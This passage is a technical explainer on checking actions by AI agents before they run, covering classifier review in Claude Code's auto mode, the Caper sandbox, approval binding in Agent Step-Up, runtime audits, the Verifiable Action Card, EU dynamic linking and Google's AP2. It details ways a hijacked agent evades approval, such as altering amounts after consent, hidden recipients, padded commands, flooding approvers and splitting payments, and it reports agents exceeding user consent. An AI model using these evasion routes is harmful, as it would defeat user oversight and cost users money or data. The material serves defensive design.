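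Claude Code's automated reviewer stops after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and hands the decisions to the user. The user therefore takes over just when the agent has been trying hardest to do something it shouldn't. When the agent runs without a user interface, Claude Code ends the process instead. This is safer if the agent has been hijacked, but it may lose hours of useful work.

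### Automated review of routine actions

The third answer is to let software make most of the decisions. Claude Code's auto mode sends riskier actions to a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision, or web pages and files that might contain hostile instructions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by mid-November.

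The case for the classifier rests mainly on its comparison with people. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the testers' study, or 89 percent, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so adding them as second reviewers would have raised the total to 943.

Data from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. In an outside test by Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The latest models already resisted all but 0.09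 percent of the attacks without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds.

The classifier can also misread consent where a careful person might not. In Anthropic's March tests, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In the missed cases it examined, it usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. For instance, it took "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

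The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the agent could usually find another way.

A reviewer that reads only commands can also miss what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard command for deleting temporary build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can remove the build folder in one project and the source code and its history in another.

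Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changed, and passes a short report to a model that decides whether to keep the result. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroyed a file. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the tasks with Caper, and in at least 35.3 percent with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1 percent of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. Auto mode was among the six, but the test used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its score may differ from that of Anthropic's version.

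Software can also decide the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to people. The monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete. In a separate test without participants, blocking both violations and unknowns cut one agent's harmful runs from 52 to 6 out of 120, while its completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknowns to the user instead and explaining what is missing. This would save some legitimate work, but it would leave people with the hardest decisions, and an attacker who can make the records incomplete could choose which requests reach them.

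Trial runs are of limited use for payments. Caper can undo a file deletion because it happened in a copy. It cannot take back an email or the 40-euro payment, so it blocks outside connections during the trial and can report only that the command tried to make one. Someone has to decide whether to allow such actions before they happen, based on a description.

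## Tying an approval to the exact action

Even a genuine, careful approval can authorise the wrong thing. The request may misdescribe the action, or the agent may change the action after the user presses Allow.

Released products have had both problems. Kodathala and colleagues cite research on "Loopjacking", in which agent products executed a different call from the one the user had approved. They also cite a report from the security company Wiz about coding agents whose approval dialogs did not match the real target of a symbolic link (a file that points to another file).

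The repair has two parts. Effect binding makes an approval valid only for one exactly specified action. Trusted rendering uses code the agent can't change to generate the text of the approval request from the action itself. Kodathala and colleagues combined the two in a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU), which they built mainly to measure how much each part helps. Most of its design comes from earlier work, including a Microsoft specification called ADR 0030.

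ASU is a gateway program that runs on a separate computer and holds the credentials for the user's services. The agent has only a session token, so it must ask the gateway to send a payment or an email.

### Putting the call into a standard form

The agent sends the gateway a tool call, *q*, which contains the tool's name, its arguments and the context, such as the user and the session. The gateway converts *q* into an effect descriptor, written Δ (the Greek letter delta), which lists everything that defines the action. For the invoice, a simplified descriptor might look like this:

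```json
{
  "tool": "send_payment",
  "amount": "40.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "payee": "Example Supplies",
  "account": "supplier-account"
}
```

The full descriptor also records the user, the session, the agent, and the request's creation and expiry times. It leaves out any explanation the agent wrote.

The gateway removes differences that don't matter, for example by putting email addresses in lower case and writing file paths out in full. It also rejects ambiguous calls. Each tool accepts only a fixed list of arguments, and a call can contain only one amount. This stops an attack in which the agent sends an amount of 10,000 and a "total" of −10,000 to pass a check that adds the two and gets zero.

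The descriptor also needs a single spelling. A program could list the currency before the amount, or add spaces between the fields, without changing the payment. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a published standard, puts the fields in a fixed order, removes optional spaces and writes each number and piece of text in only one way. The gateway then computes:

h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

JCS(Δ) is the descriptor in its standard form, SHA-256 is a hash function, and h is the 256-bit digest. The same descriptor always produces the same h, but changing the amount from "40.00" to "400.00" changes h. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest, so an attacker can't design a harmful payment that matches the digest of an approved one.

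Every program that checks the digest must follow the JCS formatting rules exactly. Microsoft's implementation of ADR 0030 instead writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Three of five sample numbers would therefore produce a different digest in a checker written in another language. This mistake would block valid approvals but not let forged ones through.

### Signing a challenge that contains the digest

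The gateway's policy determines whether to allow the call, refuse it or require the user's approval. If approval is required, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending approval. The user opens the approval page on a phone, directly from the gateway, so the agent never handles the page.

The phone holds a passkey and signs a challenge with it through WebAuthn, as a security key does. An ordinary WebAuthn challenge is a random number, but ASU computes one from the action:

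c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, h, id, n, g}))

- c is the challenge that the phone signs.
- tag is a fixed label that identifies the data as an ASU approval.
- h is the digest of the action.
- id is the identifier of this approval.
- n is a nonce, a value that the gateway uses only once.
- g is the digest of a standing permission if the user ticks "allow similar", and is otherwise empty.

In ASU, the phone's signature covers c, which depends on h, which depends on every field of Δ. The signature is therefore itself evidence of which payment the phone approved, and an outsider can verify it later with the user's public key. A server could also bind an approval by storing a random challenge next to the payment, but then only its database would connect the two, and anyone who could edit the database could attach the signature to another payment.

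The phone, like an ordinary security key, doesn't show what it is signing. ASU keeps the approval page out of the agent's reach, but the user still has to trust the gateway that supplies the page.

### Writing the request from the call

The gateway uses Δ to write the approval request, which Kodathala and colleagues call a card. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The hijacked agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker's address but doesn't mention it when describing the email. The card's title still lists both recipients because both are in the call.

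An attacker can still choose some of the values that appear on the card, so the gateway has to display them safely. In one test, the agent tried to push a command that downloads and runs a program off the screen by putting 3,000 blank characters in front of it. The card replaces the blanks with a short marker that gives their number, so the command stays visible. An agent might also name an argument "Target" to imitate one of the card's own labels, so the card lists the agent's arguments in a separate section and puts "arg." before each name.

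Different actions must also produce different cards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's server write a question for the user, which MCP's software passes on unchanged. In a test, payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through when the user accepted. MCP's specification calls for another mode for sensitive questions.

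ASU's card can include the agent's explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted. The explanation may help the user understand why the agent wants to act, but a hijacked agent could also use it to persuade them to approve.

### Executing the stored call once

After the user approves, the agent sends the identifier to the gateway. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the descriptor it stored, so the agent doesn't need to resend the payment details. If it does and their digest differs from h, the gateway returns an error and executes nothing.

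| When the agent changes 40 euros to 400 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before it sends the call to the gateway | Δ contains 400, so the card shows 400 even if the agent wrote 40 in the chat |
| While the user is reading the card | The stored call and the card still contain 40; a call for 400 needs its own approval |
| After the user approves | The digest of the new call does not match h, and the gateway executes nothing |
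| After the payment goes out | The gateway has already used the approval, so another payment needs a new one |

The gateway has to check that an approval is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of the same request arrive together, the gateway could check both before marking the approval as used, and the supplier would be paid twice. The expiry time stops an agent from saving an approval and using it days later, when the user may already have paid the invoice another way.

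Limiting each approval to a single use causes a problem when a connection fails. If the gateway sends a payment and gets no response, the payment may or may not have gone through. Sending it again could pay the invoice twice, while giving up could leave it unpaid. Many payment services accept a unique reference with each payment and ignore a second request with the same reference. The gateway could use the approval's identifier as that reference, then retry safely without asking the user again.

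Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU's design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. The proof that each approval leads to at most one execution needs no special assumptions about the user or the approval page. The proof that the user approved the exact action needs three: the user bases the decision on the card, not the agent's explanation, the attacker can't register a passkey in the user's name, and the approval page is honest. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

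### How ten agent runtimes handle approvals

Many developers build agents with a runtime, a software library that runs the model and its tools and can pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, testing nine and examining the code of the tenth, OpenClaw.

They could measure effect binding in eight approval mechanisms:

| Result | Mechanisms | What they found |
|---|---|---|
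| Held | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval, MCP | The approved call could not change |
| Held in part | Google ADK | Someone who could edit the stored session could change the call |
| Failed | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's approval hook | The call could change between approval and execution |

LangGraph and Agno, for example, execute whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes. Someone with access to that state could change an argument from 40 to 400 after the user pressed Allow, because the approval records only that the user said yes. The Loopjacking research reported this flaw in Agno up to version 3.0.9. The audit found the attack still worked in 3.1.3, the latest version tested.

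In five mechanisms, a single-use approval also worked again if someone restored an earlier copy of the agent's saved state. The record of its use was part of that state, so restoring the old copy erased it.

None of the seven mechanisms tested for flooding limited how many requests an agent could make in one run. In five runtimes, the model could create 20 pending approvals in a single turn. No runtime produced a signed record that an outsider could verify.

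The audit covers what these libraries do by default. A developer can add the missing checks, for instance by storing the approved call where the agent can't change it. The audit excluded Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor because they are proprietary, so its results do not apply to them.

### What each part prevents

To measure binding and rendering separately, Kodathala and colleagues tested nine versions of the gateway, most of which lacked some part of the full design. In each of 27,108 scripted trials, a hijacked agent attacked the approval. Programs stood in for human approvers and missed differences at rates the researchers assumed, such as a 20 percent chance of overlooking a change in the first part of an email address.

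The attacks that came after the approval changed the arguments, used an approval twice, extended a standing permission to a new recipient, or redirected a symbolic link. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session or run, but ASU's binding stopped them every time. This is expected, since the gateway never executes a changed call.

Trusted rendering depended more on the approver. The test used 609 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, each pairing a user's task with a malicious instruction. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested the malicious action. When the agent wrote the approval request, 54 percent of the attacks succeeded. With ASU's card, 3 percent succeeded, all using actions that the policy allowed without asking.

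Those figures assume an approver who compares every detail of the request with the task, which no person does reliably. ASU's card made no difference for a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, and 54 percent of the attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation cut this to 5 percent. Designers should therefore consider leaving the agent's explanation out of approval requests, at least for payments.

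A short card can also let more attacks through. When the card displayed only the payee and amount, 20 percent of attacks succeeded against an imperfect approver, compared with 6 percent for the full card. The shorter card suits a bank transfer better than an email, where the harmful part may be in the text or an extra recipient.

### Language models as approvers

Some products already use a model to review an agent's actions, as Claude Code does in auto mode. Kodathala and colleagues therefore gave the same requests to 15 language models from nine companies. The set contained 23 attacks and 11 harmless near misses, which looked suspicious but matched what the user had asked for, such as a large payment.

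The models refused 30 percent of the attacks when they read only the agent's description, and 98 percent with the card. Every model improved, and the weakest refused 90 percent. In the example with the hidden email copy, all 15 models approved the agent's description but refused the card.

The models also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests when they read the card, but none when they read the description. Much of the increase came from dummy text, such as "<report placeholder>", that the researchers had used in place of real messages. The models gave that text as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 percent. The set of requests was small, so neither figure is a good estimate for a real product.

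The results also don't show how people would respond. In the Cumulative Consent Ledger test, human volunteers who saw the exact arguments still approved many harmful requests. Those requests were harder to judge because the harm came from earlier steps, but people may also read less carefully than models do.

### Flooding and the second device

ASU did not stop an agent from wearing down its approver. When a hijacked agent could make up to 30 different harmful requests in a session, a simulated human who sometimes missed details approved at least one in every session. The attack still succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of sessions after ASU allowed only one open request at a time, limited calls to six a minute, and locked the agent out after three refusals. Binding an approval to the exact action doesn't help here because the user did approve the action that executes.

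The phone also made no measurable difference. A version that showed the same card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or signature, matched ASU in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 comparisons of scripted attacks. The other three differed only because ASU offered "allow similar" and the computer version didn't.

The experiments could hardly have shown a benefit from the phone, because no attack interfered with the computer's screen. A hijacked agent that can run commands might interfere with it, and then a separate device would help. The phone's passkey also provides the signature that an outsider can check after a dispute. For a product whose agent can't reach the approval panel, these results suggest adding binding and a card written from the call before adding phone confirmation.

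The "allow similar" option reduced successful attacks from 20 percent to none for a simulated approver who read the card imperfectly, because the gateway automatically rejected new recipients. But for an approver who often clicked without reading, it raised successful attacks from 30 to 70 percent, because one careless click covered several later actions.

### The Verifiable Action Card

ASU works with tool calls, which list the payee and amount. For agents that click buttons on websites, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, describe a way to recover these details from the page:

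1. The browser marks everything that comes from the page as untrusted before it passes the text to the model.
2. When the agent is about to click a button that might submit something, code outside the model reads the form that the button belongs to, including its hidden fields. It extracts the destination, recipient, amount and any file.
3. The code compares these with the user's instruction. It raises the risk level if the recipient or amount is not in the instruction, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something.
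4. The browser displays the details in its own interface, where the page can't change them, with Deny as the default.
5. As the form leaves the browser, the code checks the recipient and amount again. If either has changed since the approval, it stops the submission.

In one test, a page has a button labelled "Save draft" whose form contains hidden instructions to transfer 5,000 to an attacker. An approval request based on the label would describe the action as saving a draft, but the card shows a transfer, with its recipient and amount. In the 40-euro payment, the fifth step would catch a page that displayed 40 until the user approved and then changed the form to 400.

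Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 tasks, 13 of which were attacks, with five models. Without an approval step, 78 percent of the attacks succeeded. Asking for approval using the button's label reduced this only to 72 percent, while the card reduced it to zero. The agents completed 78 percent of the legitimate tasks with the card and 80 percent without it.

The approver was again a program that refused every action the card marked as risky. The result therefore shows that the rules flagged the attacks or the final check stopped them, but not that a person would heed the warning.

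The method is also limited to what the page's form contains, so if a shop keeps the price on its server and the form includes only an order number, the browser can't recover the amount from the form. The final check covers only a few fields, so a page might still change the text of a message after the user has approved it. The card has no signature, so the user has only the browser's own log as evidence if someone later disputes the approval.

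### The EU rule for payments

European law already requires effect binding, called dynamic linking, for many payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires that any change to the amount or payee invalidate the authentication code, and that payment providers accept each code only once.

The regulation also requires a form of trusted rendering. Providers must protect the authenticity and integrity of the information they display to the payer, from when the code is generated until it is used. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, has explained that the regulation doesn't specify a technical solution or require the payer's own device to compute the code.

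Providers may skip the code for remote payments of up to 30 euros, within limits on the number or total of such payments, but the invoice is too large for that exemption. A bank may also skip the code if the supplier is on the user's list of trusted payees, or if the bank's own analysis rates the payment as low risk. An agent could then pay the supplier without a new code from the user. Adding a payee to the trusted list requires strong authentication, and an agent product should treat that step at least as seriously as a payment, because it can remove the code check from many later payments.

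Dynamic linking covers less than ASU does. The code doesn't have to cover the invoice number or the goods, and for a batch of payments it has to cover only the total and the list of payees. If the user approves 40 euros to one supplier and 400 to another, an agent could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the payees, and a code that met only this minimum would remain valid.

The EU plans to replace these rules. The Council of the EU's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026) keeps the link to a specific amount and payee, and gives the EBA a year after the law enters into force to draft new technical standards, including the exemptions. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for December 14, 2026, and most provisions will not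 apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) binds a purchase to the merchant's record of the order. Under the current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs a checkout that lists what the user is buying and the price. The agent then prepares two documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the user authorised the purchase, and the Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that the user authorised the payment.

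Both mandates contain the same hash of the signed checkout. If the agent obtains approval for a 40-euro checkout and then substitutes a 400-euro one, the hash no longer matches and the companies must reject the new checkout. AP2 is meant to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping by agents. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires the same JCS rules that ASU uses.

A hash can also reveal information, because someone who knows a shop's prices could hash likely orders until one matched. AP2 prevents this by requiring the merchant to use a signature that includes a random element, so identical orders produce different hashes.

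The user approves the mandates on what AP2 calls a Trusted Surface, which must not use a language model. If the user is present, they approve the final checkout. If they expect to be away, they sign "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs the final mandates with its own key. The merchant and payment companies check that the purchase stays within those limits.

An open mandate gives the user less control over the exact action. A mandate to spend up to 50 euros at a particular supplier would cover the 40-euro invoice, but also a 49-euro purchase the user never wanted. AP2 recommends that such mandates expire as soon as practical.

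Kodathala and colleagues tested the software Google published with AP2. Its mandate checks rejected every attempt to change a payment, but the researchers found weaknesses around those checks. The sample approval card displays a name the merchant chooses, while the mandate binds the merchant's identifier, so two payees can look the same to the user. A spending limit applies to the total only if the developer stores earlier payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the limit can together exceed it.

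*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens before and between the signatures in AP2. It lists 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high-risk in at least one setup. The researchers demonstrated these on a system they built themselves, because no complete public version of AP2 was available. The mandates protect the order once the user has signed it, but not the product listings, search results and messages the agent used to prepare it. An agent that reads a false listing can therefore prepare a valid mandate for the wrong product.

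Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, examined AP2 and three similar protocols. They concluded that checking each message separately is not enough, because the authorisation, the payment and the service delivered must belong to the same transaction. For example, a valid approval for one order does not authorise an otherwise valid payment for another.

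| Design | What the approval fixes | Who produces the request | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASU | Every argument of the call | The gateway, from the call | A signature that outsiders can verify |
| Verifiable Action Card | Mainly the recipient and amount | The browser, from the page's form | The browser's log |
| EU dynamic linking | The amount and payee | The payment provider | Depends on the provider |
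| AP2, user present | The merchant's signed checkout | A Trusted Surface | Signed mandates and receipts |
| AP2, user absent | Limits on later purchases | A Trusted Surface | Signed mandates and receipts |

### What binding cannot fix

Binding doesn't make the information in a call true. Suppose a criminal sends the user a fake Example Supplies invoice with the criminal's own account number. The agent copies the number correctly, the card displays it correctly, and the user approves exactly the payment that goes out. A warning that this is the first payment to the account might help, and so might a check by the bank that the name matches the account. The Paypers reports that providers in the euro area have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 2025.

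The descriptor may also leave out what an action depends on. If someone edits the project file that "make clean" uses after the approval, the command deletes different files, but its digest remains the same. The gateway could include a digest of the file in Δ, but it would first have to identify which files the command depends on. It could do this by running the command in an isolated copy, as Caper does.

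Binding also has no effect on actions that don't need approval. In one scripted attack, the agent split a 500-dollar payout into ten payments of 50 dollars, each too small to require approval, and the attack succeeded every time. When the gateway also limited the total paid over ten minutes, the attack always failed. An attacker could still spread the payments over a longer period, so a product may need daily and monthly limits as well.

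An agent can also bypass the gateway if it can use a browser where the user is signed in to their bank or to a shop that has their card saved. Developers have to remove these routes or put the same check on each of them, which is difficult when the agent's main purpose is to use the user's accounts in the user's own browser.

Binding doesn't protect a user who misjudges an accurate approval card or approves it without reading it. The signature then proves which payment their device signed, and it could count against them if they later ask for the money back.
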